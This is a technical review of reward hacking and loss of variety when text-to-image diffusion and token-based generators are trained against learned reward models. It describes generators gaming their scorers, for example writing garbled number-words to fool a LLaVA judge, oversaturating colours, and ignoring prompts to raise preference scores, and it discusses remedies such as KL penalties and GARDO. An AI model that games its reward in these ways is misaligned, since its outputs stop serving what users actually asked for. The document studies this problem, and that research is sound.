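A more sensible reward can still leave many image qualities unprotected. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares Flow-GRPO with the paper's own method, Adv-GRPO, on the task of writing legible text in images. Both methods brought Stable Diffusion 3 to 91% accuracy, but Adv-GRPO won 85.3% of the comparisons on aesthetics. Since accuracy was equal, the task didn't require Flow-GRPO's images to be less attractive. A text-reading reward doesn't penalize the model for making images less attractive as long as the text stays legible.

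### Writing that misleads a judge

Black and colleagues used LLaVA's descriptions of the pictures for one of their rewards. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the diffusion model learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One sample has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, so even a rough spelling was apparently enough to mislead LLaVA. This is a typographic attack, which works because networks that connect images with text can confuse a written word with the thing it names.

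With LLaVA as the judge, nearly all the pictures of animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but did not distinguish between them. Pictures of such scenes in the original training data may mostly be illustrations, in which case the model was only following the prompt. Or LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily than photographs, which would make the change an exploit.

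Garbled writing has also appeared in much newer models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 and found that some reward models encourage garbled text that the prompt never requested. The cause may differ from the turtle case, because a general preference score doesn't involve counting. Perhaps the score is higher for images with something that looks like text, whether or not the words make sense.

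### A taste that overrides the prompt

A preference score combines how attractive an image is with how well it fits the prompt. If people usually chose the more colourful of two images, the score may rise with colour even when the prompt calls for something drab.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Pref-GRPO* how strongly such a bias can steer a diffusion model. They trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on different rewards. With HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge, they became unnaturally dark while the score kept rising. The generator and method were the same, so the opposite results must have come from the reward. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, reports a similar contrast between two popular rewards. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright light, rich detail and vivid colours,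 while PickScore gives higher scores to dim light, simple compositions and muted colours.

HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, still has this problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on artistic style, pairs deliberately unattractive photographs with clean generated images and uses HPSv3 to score both against a prompt that asks for the unattractive style. The photographs fit the prompt better, but HPSv3 strongly favours the clean images. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows the same bias in training. In one example, HPSv3 favours a colour image although the prompt asks for black and white. When the researchers trained the sampling parameters of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX on HPSv3, the resulting images usually won more comparisons judged by HPSv3 but fewer judged by Google's Gemini.

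These examples suggest that the highest score a faithful image can reach depends on the prompt. A black-and-white photograph can't earn whatever HPSv3 gives for colour, so once the model reaches that ceiling, it can gain more reward only by ignoring the prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang et al., 2026) makes these unequal ceilings central to its explanation of reward hacking. It attributes the hacking to the common practice of minimizing $C - R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is the image's reward and $C$ is one target for all prompts, but $C$ is a constant that drops out of the gradient, so it can't cause the hacking by itself. The point about ceilings still holds, because maximization continues after a faithful image has reached the best score available for its prompt.

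The exploits can also change what a picture shows. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiNa-LRM, a reward model built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Most image generators work on a compressed form of the image, called the latent. DiNa-LRM scores the latent directly, which saves memory and computation. The researchers fine-tuned DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 human comparisons, then used it to train the same Stable Diffusion model with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. They tracked PickScore as a held-out reward.

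At first, both scores rose together. Later in training, PickScore stalled or even declined, while the DiNa-LRM score levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, Liu and colleagues saw two kinds of hacking:

- The model occasionally added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. DiNa-LRM tends to give higher scores to images with people in them.
- When the prompt didn't specify a realistic or photographic style, the images drifted towards anime or illustration.

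PickScore alone is weak evidence of hacking, because it also has biases and agreed with human choices in only 69% of pairs across four test sets. The visible changes strengthen the case. Liu and colleagues add that a reward model that scores latents may miss some defects that appear only in the pixels.

Ba and colleagues expect a reward model to be easier to exploit if it predicts human choices poorly. Their example is the CLIP score, which matched people's preferences in only 60% of image pairs. Training on the CLIP score alone for 400 steps raised it by 7.3% but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP, a preference model with 88% accuracy, by 4.4%.

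Even a more accurate reward model can be exploited, though. DiNa-LRM agreed with human choices in 71.5% of Liu and colleagues' test pairs, slightly more than HPSv2 or PickScore, and HPSv3 did best of all the models they tested, at 74.8%, but training exploited both DiNa-LRM and HPSv3. Ban and colleagues trained a preference model on about 5 million human votes. When they optimized FLUX.2-dev against it alone, the score kept rising while the actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. The images also drifted towards photorealism, even for prompts that asked for a cartoon, the reverse of the drift under DiNa-LRM. Accuracy on a fixed set of image pairs is a limited test because optimization can produce images unlike any in the set.

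### The same kinds of reward on a token-by-token generator

Hong and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of rewards. They used Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, so their results are direct evidence about the rewards but not about diffusion models.

They trained the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters under four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a judge called ORM, and HPS combined with the detector. ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scores along the way. With HPS alone, the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The results for the smaller model were:

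| Training reward | What improved | What got worse | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and LAION aesthetic score | Correctness of objects and fit to the prompt | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| Detector | Its own score | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Bare scenes centred on the object |
| ORM | Its own score | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Bare scenes centred on the object |
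| HPS and detector | Both scores, more moderately | Colours remained unrealistic | Saturated, with HPS dominating |

Three general scores, PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. If the images had improved overall, at least some of these scores should have risen.

Hong and colleagues found distorted objects under every reward, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. They interpret these as a deeper form of reward hacking, in which the model gets high scores without learning to draw coherent objects. They tracked defects during training with their own detector, ArtifactReward, and found that none of the four rewards meaningfully reduced them. This result fits equally well with a milder reading, in which training failed to remove the defects but didn't cause them.

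Their test on 202 pairs of clean and defective images helps to explain why the defects persisted. The counts for each reward model were:

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
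| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

The 53% for HPS is no evidence that it detects defects. HPS was seven pairs above half, and random guessing on 202 pairs would typically land about seven away from half.

The detector and ORM mostly gave ties, but otherwise they favoured the clean image about three times as often as the defective one. The detector is meant to find the requested object, so a tie is correct if both images contain a racket, even if one racket is bent. The LAION score and MANIQA are more worrying because they favoured the defective image by margins that chance would rarely produce. If the 202 pairs are representative, training on either metric could make defects more common.

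### Does the flaw lie in the reward or in the generator?

The oversaturated colours seem to come from the reward, because they appear in different kinds of model. Optimizing for HPS produced them both in Janus-Pro, which builds an image token by token, and in FLUX.1-dev, which refines the whole image at every step. Clark and colleagues had also found that images became more colourful and less photographic when they trained a diffusion model on HPSv2 by direct backpropagation.

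Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which amplifies the reward model's errors when scores are nearly equal. This division probably makes hacking faster, but it can't be necessary, because the colours also shifted under backpropagation, which doesn't rank images within a group.

Hong and colleagues' finding that one score rises while others fall has a close counterpart in diffusion models. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic score with several methods, stopping each when the score was close to 6.0. DDPO raised the score from 5.51 to 6.00, but all ten of the other measures that had a value for the original model got worse. For example, PickScore fell from 21.29 to 20.99 and HPS from 0.280 to 0.266, while NIQE, which is higher for less natural-looking images,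 rose from 4.13 to 6.97.

The training method made a difference too. At nearly the same aesthetic score, ImageReward ranged from 0.68 to 0.97 across the six existing methods that Yan and colleagues compared with their own. The same reward can therefore do quite different amounts of damage for the same gain. (The methods did not include ReFL or DRaFT, so this doesn't settle the comparison with backpropagation.)

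The damage also depends on the generator, because a push towards vivid colours that improves plain images can spoil vibrant ones. *Follow-Your-Preference* found that HPSv2 gave pleasing results with FLUX.1 Fill, whose images start out plain, while PickScore suited BrushNet, whose images are already vibrant.

Unstable updates may also cause some of the damage in Janus-Pro. *STAGE* (2025) reports that GRPO frequently degrades the model's images, and that rewarding entropy, which keeps its token choices less certain, partly restores their quality. The paper attributes the problem to the instability of reinforcement learning and to how sensitive token-by-token generation is to the shape of the probability distribution. Hong and colleagues' HPS run, which collapsed after step 1,200, may therefore combine reward hacking with unstable training. Diffusion components can be unstable too. *MAR-GRPO*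 (2026) trains a hybrid of token-by-token and diffusion generators on HPS, and finds that keeping the diffusion decoder fixed makes training more stable.

The evidence is thinnest for distorted objects. The 202-pair test's results for the reward models don't depend on the generator, so a diffusion model trained on HPS would also get little pressure to draw coherent objects. But Hong and colleagues' counts from Janus-Pro can't show how many defects it would produce, because that depends on the generator's own weaknesses.

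### Did hacking make the models worse overall?

By Hong and colleagues' own definition, reward hacking means that performance on the true objective gets worse. Yet most of their trained models beat the untrained one on outside benchmarks. WISE uses GPT-4o to rate images for prompts that require world knowledge, LMM4LMM uses two fine-tuned judges for image quality and fit to the prompt, and EvalAlign measures how faithful the content is to reality and to the prompt. Higher is better on all three:

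| Training reward | WISE, 1B | WISE, 7B | LMM4LMM, 1B | LMM4LMM, 7B | EvalAlign, 1B | EvalAlign, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.911 | 0.981 | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.931 | 0.956 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.977 | 1.006 | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.985 | 1.016 | 0.784 | 0.896 |

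Of the 24 scores for trained models, 18 are higher than the untrained model's, one of them by only 0.0004. The combined reward improved all six of its scores, though its EvalAlign score for the larger model matches the detector's to four decimal places, which may be a copying error. The claim of overall harm fits well only when HPS was the only reward, since that training lowered all three of the 7B model's scores.

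With HPS as the reward, GPT-4o's realism rating rose from 0.355 to 0.452 for the 1B model but fell from 0.547 to 0.475 for the 7B model. A plausible explanation is that the 1B model started out so weak that even a biased reward could improve it. The 7B model would have gained less from the useful part of the reward, while the bias could harm it just as much.

These benchmarks also give little weight to the defects that Hong and colleagues emphasize. WISE bases 70% of its score on whether the content is right and only 20% on realism, so a misshapen mooncake can still earn most of the credit for a prompt about the food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. EvalAlign measures these defects more directly, and the changes in its scores were small and mixed. The Janus-Pro models most likely got better at including what the prompt asked for but stayed about as bad at drawing it. However, all three benchmarks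 rely on automatic judges, which may also miss some flaws.

Whether optimizing a reward improves a diffusion model's images depends on how hard and how carefully one trains. Yan and colleagues' DDPO model was worse on all ten of the other measures, and Ban and colleagues saw quality fall when they optimized a preference score alone. But the same score contributed to a real improvement when they combined it with checks on the content and on known exploits. FLUX.2-dev's rating in blind user votes rose from 1,133 to 1,202. Under the usual Elo formula, this means winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model.

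Averages can also hide hacking on particular prompts. A model may improve on most requests and still add colour whenever a prompt asks for a black-and-white photograph. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that score worse than the baseline on every reward. Hong and colleagues' benchmark averages can't show how often their models produced such images.

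## Why does reward training make images less varied?

Reward training makes images less varied for two reasons, and both can apply in the same run. First, a model maximises the training objective by producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, even if the scores are perfect. Second, the reward model may give higher scores to certain styles, faces or colours whatever the prompt, so images for different prompts become more alike. A more accurate reward model can correct the second problem but not the first.

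### Why one image takes all the probability

The collapse proof by Jena and colleagues covers a model that could produce any distribution $p$ over images for a prompt. They choose $p$ to maximize the expected reward $\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx$, where probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. To enforce the total, they add a Lagrange multiplier $m$, which acts as a price per unit of probability:

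$$\int p(x)\,[r(x) - m]\,dx + m.$$

Wherever $r(x)$ is below $m$, any probability lowers the integral, so $p(x) = 0$ is best there. If $r(x)$ were above $m$ anywhere, adding probability there would raise the integral without limit, so $m$ must be at least the highest reward. It can't be higher, because $p$ would then be zero everywhere and couldn't add up to 1. So $m$ equals the highest reward, and the model produces only images that reach it, even if there is just one.

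The proof also explains why one attempted remedy failed. Clark and colleagues used dropout rates above 95%, so that each score came from a small random part of the reward network, but their model still collapsed. A reward with dropout, averaged over the random choices, is just another fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image.

### An example with three types of image

Developers usually keep a KL penalty or stop early, so a real model ends up between the reference model and full collapse. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with plain photographs 60% of the time, colourful photographs 30% of the time and glossy illustrations 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The best solution under a KL penalty multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. At $\beta = 1$, the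 three weights are 0.6, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.74$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%.

| $\beta$ | Plain | Colourful | Glossy | Mean reward | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
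| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how evenly the probability is spread, and its exponential is the effective number of types. Variety first rises, because the high-scoring types start out rare, and then falls almost to nothing. A rise in variety early in a run therefore does not show that the variety will last. If the best-scoring type had been the most common from the start, variety would have fallen throughout.

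The KL penalty gives limited protection against this loss of variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum leaves some probability on every output the reference model can produce, and presents this as preventing mode collapse. In the last row of the table, that guarantee holds even though plain photographs have a probability of only 3 in 10,000. The penalty is weak here because the reference model already produced glossy illustrations one time in ten. Switching to them entirely gives a KL of only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, which at $\beta = 0.2$ subtracts 0.46 points, while the mean reward rises by 1.5. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL term merely opposes the pressure from the objective, so developers have to tune it carefully.

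### How the other types disappear

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the path to collapse with an equation from evolutionary theory. Let $w_k$ be the share of type $k$ among the model's images and $\bar r_k$ its average reward. Then

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big).$$

Training makes image types that score above the current average more common and the rest less common. In the example, the average starts at 0.5, so colourful photographs become more common at first. Once the growing share of glossy illustrations raises the average above 1, colourful photographs become less common too.

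The equation has the solution $w_k(t) \propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}$, which is the formula for the KL-penalized optimum with training time $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. So training without a penalty would pass through the mixtures in the table at times 1, 2 and 5. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping. The equation is an idealization, because a real network uses the same weights for all types and can't adjust each type's share independently.

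Real training can also lose a type of image more permanently than the equation suggests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the model learns only from images it currently samples. With the mixture in the last row, only about one in 160 groups of 24 images would include a plain photograph. In the other groups, neither the reward nor the KL penalty gives any direct signal to bring plain photographs back.

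The reward doesn't encourage variety either, because it scores each image separately. The twenty-fourth glossy illustration in a group scores as high as the first.

*DiverseGRPO* also measured when variety arises during sampling, by letting images share their first denoising steps and then diverge, and comparing how similar the results were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. These steps fix the overall structure, which helps explain why images from a collapsed model share poses and viewpoints as well as textures.

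### Does the quality of the reward still matter?

Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking comes from the objective and not from deficient rewards. This holds only if any collapse onto a few images counts as reward hacking. The proof shows that the objective favors a single image, but which image depends on the reward. With a perfect reward, it would be the best possible image for the prompt, and repeating it would be monotonous but wouldn't exploit a flaw in the reward.

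The paper's own appendix reports a worse effect of training on preference scores. The images looked more like cartoons even when the prompt asked for a photo, and they matched those prompts less well. It also reports that most reward models trained on large preference datasets agree with held-out human choices at most 65–70% of the time. These observations suggest that the rewards are flawed.

The proof also treats each prompt separately. With a perfect reward, every prompt for a Cubist painting would give the same image, and so would every prompt for a Rococo painting, but the two images would still differ in style. The objective alone therefore can't explain why a model gives both the same look. The explanation must also involve a biased reward, or training on some prompts that changes the outputs for others through the shared weights.

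Even the collapse within one prompt depends partly on the reward. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this case but assume that the reward isn't flat at its maximum. Some rewards are flat there, such as a counter that gives full marks to every image with exactly five giraffes, whatever the landscape, weather or camera angle. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps all those images in their original proportions. Without the penalty, nothing restores a type of image that training happens to lose. A learned preference score almost never ties, so even a slight bias can determine which image scores highest.

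The biases can be specific. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested seven scoring models on 16,000 synthetic faces, made by varying 40 attributes on 100 base images, and found a bias towards attractive faces regardless of the caption. The LAION aesthetic score, for instance, correlated positively with blond hair (0.37) and arched eyebrows (0.32) and negatively with moustaches (−0.31). ImageReward had less of this bias, possibly because its instructions to human raters put the least weight on personal taste.

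### How to measure variety

Researchers need separate measures for bad images and for similar ones. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses preference scores to check for semantic collapse (bad images) and the average distance between images to check for diversity collapse (similar images).

**Pairwise distance.** A network turns each image into an embedding, and this measure averages the distances between embeddings of images for the same prompt. A common choice of network is DreamSim, which is fine-tuned on human judgements of visual similarity. The average is easy to compute but becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If the images fall into $m$ equally common and completely different types, the average dissimilarity is $1 - 1/m$, so going from 10 types to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

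Average similarity also ignores whether features vary together. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) uses a toy setting with coloured shapes, where two items have similarity 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. In a large set of half blue circles and half yellow squares, the average similarity is 0.5. It is also 0.5 in a set with equal numbers of all four combinations, even though that set is more varied.

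**The Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng's own measure separates these two sets. Put the similarities between $n$ images in a matrix $K$, with 1 for identical images, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Then

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all the images are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. The two sets of shapes score 2.0 and 2.8. In the three-type example, if images of the same type were identical and images of different types had nothing in common, the eigenvalues would be the shares of the types, and the score would be the effective number in the table.

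The Vendi score doesn't measure quality, so a set of unrelated noise patterns could score highly, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using it with a quality measure. Rare types also have little effect on the score. A type that makes up one image in a hundred raises it by at most about 6%, so a model can lose many such types before anyone notices. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give rare items more weight, and another that is most sensitive to duplicates. The score also depends on the embedding, so *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) collected human judgements of variety, one attribute at a time, to test which embeddings match those judgements.

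Recall, one measure of coverage, is how much of the original model's range the trained model still covers. Because the original model is the standard, any shift away from it lowers recall, even if the new images are just as varied. For example, in Liu and Li's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a sampler called CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's embedding, raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, from 79 to 83 while recall fell from 1.00 to 0.66. Recall also partly tracks image quality, according to *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023).

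Another way to measure coverage is to prompt a model for each attribute in a list, such as different art styles, and measure how much the images vary across the list. This detects models that give every prompt the same look, but it can miss a model that follows each prompt correctly but produces the same image every time that prompt is repeated.

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues applied several of these measures to Stable Diffusion 1.5 after GRPO training on PickScore, using 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The average DreamSim distance fell from 0.75 to 0.38, the Vendi score from 79 to 37, and recall from 1.00 to 0.20. The drop in distance is the clearest evidence that images for the same prompt became more alike. A set of 40 images can't have a Vendi score above 40, so the score of 79 presumably comes from pooling images across prompts and partly reflects differences between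 the prompts. With a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), the Vendi score still fell to 44.

### DivGenBench and preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use the term preference mode collapse for a model's convergence on a narrow set of outputs that a preference score favours. They built DivGenBench to measure it, and the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* calls it the first benchmark designed for this purpose. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions:

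| Dimension | What the prompts vary | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and one of 40 facial features | Average similarity between faces (lower is more varied) |
| Style | 27 art styles | Range of real paintings that the images resemble, relative to a reference set of real paintings |
| Layout | 80 kinds of object, in groups of two to five | How little the objects' positions overlap between images for the same prompt |
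| Tone | 18 keywords for saturation, contrast and brightness | Spread of these three properties across images |

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300 steps each, first on HPS (version 2.1) alone and then on HPS combined with the CLIP score.

| Model | HPS | Face similarity ↓ | Style ↑ | Layout ↑ | Tone ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained on the reward | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
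| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

Training on HPS alone reduced variety on all four measures with both methods. With Flow-GRPO, style coverage fell by three quarters and spread in tone fell by more than half.

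Layout is the only dimension that DivGenBench measures within a single prompt, so it is the benchmark's closest measure of the collapse in Jena and colleagues' proof. For the other three dimensions, DivGenBench compares images from prompts that ask for different things, so the objective alone shouldn't make the images alike. The large losses in style and tone therefore suggest that HPS is biased.

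The results with the combined reward support this. Adding the CLIP score changed the reward but not the training method, and Flow-GRPO's style coverage tripled from 0.044 to 0.133. However, HPS scores also rose less with the combined reward, so part of the recovery may come from weaker optimization of HPS. Comparing style coverage at equal HPS scores would separate the two explanations.

The measures themselves have a gap, because they reward spread without checking it against each prompt. A model that made the "muted colours" images vivid and the "neon" images grey would have an excellent tone score. Human judgements partly fill this gap. Chen and colleagues showed 20 people 80 sets of images and asked which model best reflected the requested variety without repeating itself. For tone, people chose the original FLUX model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. (The remaining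 votes went to two other methods, including the paper's own remedy, D²-Align, which trained the generator for only 20 steps.)

### When is less variety a loss?

Before reward training, some of a model's variety consists of mistakes, so variety is worth keeping only in what the prompt leaves open. If the prompt asks for five giraffes and the model sometimes draws one, two or eight, training it to always draw five makes it less varied but better. In the three-type example, losing the plain photographs would be an improvement if they were malformed, but entropy would fall by the same amount either way.

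The value of variety depends on how many images the user needs. Someone who wants one good picture loses little if the model always produces that picture, but someone who wants to choose from several loses a lot. With the mixture at $\beta = 1$, a set of four images includes at least one colourful photograph 85% of the time, compared with only 8% at $\beta = 0.2$. The *DiverseGRPO* paper lists digital art, advertising and game design as fields where variety matters. It also matters when the images are used to train other models.

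Some evidence suggests that people notice the loss of variety. In a study by Jena and colleagues, 36 participants compared sets of nine images from a reward-trained model with sets from a sampler that mixes that model with the original. They preferred the mixed sampler for both variety and quality. But its individual images may also have been better, so the votes on quality don't show that people value variety for its own sake.

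The loss of variety is harder to defend when the user asked for something specific. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO defaulted to one aesthetic even when prompts asked for low-key lighting or black and white, and produced near-identical faces for prompts that described different people. In these cases the model no longer follows the prompt, which hurts even a user who wants only one image.

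Prompts often leave a person's appearance open, so reward optimization can also make the people in images less varied. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimized images for HPS and ImageReward and found that varied subjects converged to White ones. Optimizing for reward models also made images more sexualized. The method, ReNO, adjusts each image's starting noise without changing the generator's weights, so these changes reflect what the reward models score highly, not the details of a training run. A user who requests a single portrait may see nothing wrong with it, because the harm appears only across many users' requests, as the people pictured look increasingly alike.

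## What has reduced these failures in image models?

Remedies for these failures keep the trained model close to the reference model, improve the reward, or encourage varied outputs. Each approach has reduced reward hacking or diversity collapse in experiments, but none has made it safe to train indefinitely. Most of the evidence comes from automatic scores, which may share flaws with the reward used in training.

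### Building the KL penalty into the loss

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, turned the KL penalty into a prediction task. Under the penalty, the best possible model satisfies $\log(p^*/p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$, but it is the same for every image of a prompt, so it disappears when one subtracts the equation for image $b$ from the equation for image $a$:

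$$\log\frac{p^*(x^a)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^a)} - \log\frac{p^*(x^b)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^b)} = \frac{r(x^a) - r(x^b)}{\beta}.$$

PRDP replaces $p^*$ with the trained model, samples pairs of images, and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Like DDPO, it uses the probabilities of the denoising steps instead of the probability of the finished image.

To test the penalty, Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, using 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO, which has no penalty, produced similar images for every animal by the end of training. PRDP with $\beta = 0.1$ did the same and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With $\beta = 10$, the aesthetic score still rose well above the original model's, and the images kept matching their prompts, as measured by HPSv2 and PickScore. The two PRDP runs differed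 only in $\beta$, so comparing them is more informative than comparing PRDP with DDPO. The results also show that a penalty only helps if it is strong enough. In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.00003 or less. HPSv2 and PickScore, the rewards in most of those runs, vary over a narrower range than the aesthetic score, but the penalty was still far weaker.

PRDP also fixed a separate problem, training collapse. On more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO lowered its training reward, HPSv2, from 0.269 to 0.246, while PRDP raised it to 0.318. Deng and colleagues suspect the cause is DDPO's normalization, which compares each image's score with past scores for the same prompt. With so many prompts, each came up only about five times during the run. When they turned this normalization off in a run with 45 prompts, DDPO became unstable too.

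### Does the penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval with or without the KL penalty. With the penalty, the automatic rating of image quality ended at 4.01, almost as high as before training, compared with 2.77 without it. The main drawback was that training took longer.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, are less optimistic. They found that the penalty slows the growth of the reward, but that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach comparable rewards. This similarity was judged by looking at the images, not measured, but if it holds, the penalty mostly delays hacking.

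In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report numbers relevant to the disagreement. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't need the probabilities of denoising steps. They measured diversity as the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Run | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
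|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 4.23 | 11.8 |
| $\beta = 0.04$ | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 4.87 | 13.9 |
| $\beta = 0.04$ | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 4.55 | 13.7 |

At nearly the same GenEval score, HPSv3 was 10.04 with the penalty and 5.66 without it, which is hard to explain if the penalty only delayed overoptimization. But PickScore was almost as low with the penalty as without it, and all three quality scores fell as the penalized run continued from 400 to 1,200 steps. The penalty also did little for variety.

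Both findings are consistent with theory. The penalized optimum has the smallest KL from the reference model of any distribution with the same average reward, because a distribution with equal reward and a smaller KL would score higher on the objective. The penalty therefore discourages changes that don't raise the reward, such as blurring the background when the reward comes from an object detector. It does much less to prevent changes that do raise the reward, such as saturating the colours under HPS. It should therefore help more with a reward that doesn't measure image quality than with a biased preference score. The favourable results above are for GenEval, which fits this explanation, but Liang and colleagues report severe hacking with GenEval too. A quantitative comparison across several rewards would help test the explanation.

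### Penalizing only the suspicious images

A penalty on every image also holds back the good ones. GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, applies it only to images whose reward looks too good to be true. For each image $x$, it computes

$$U(x) = w(r(x)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(\hat r_1(x)) + w(\hat r_2(x))\big],$$

where $w$ is the share of other images in the batch that $x$ beats on a given score. The training reward is $r$, and $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two. Then $U = 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, and the image is a likely exploit. At first GARDO penalizes the 10% of images with the highest $U$, and it adjusts this share as training proceeds.

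GARDO makes three other changes. It replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the KL passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. It drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. And it adds a bonus for variety, which the discussion of variety below explains. These are the results after 2,000 steps of GRPO on GenEval:

| Run | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
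|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| Same, with $\beta = 0.01$ on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

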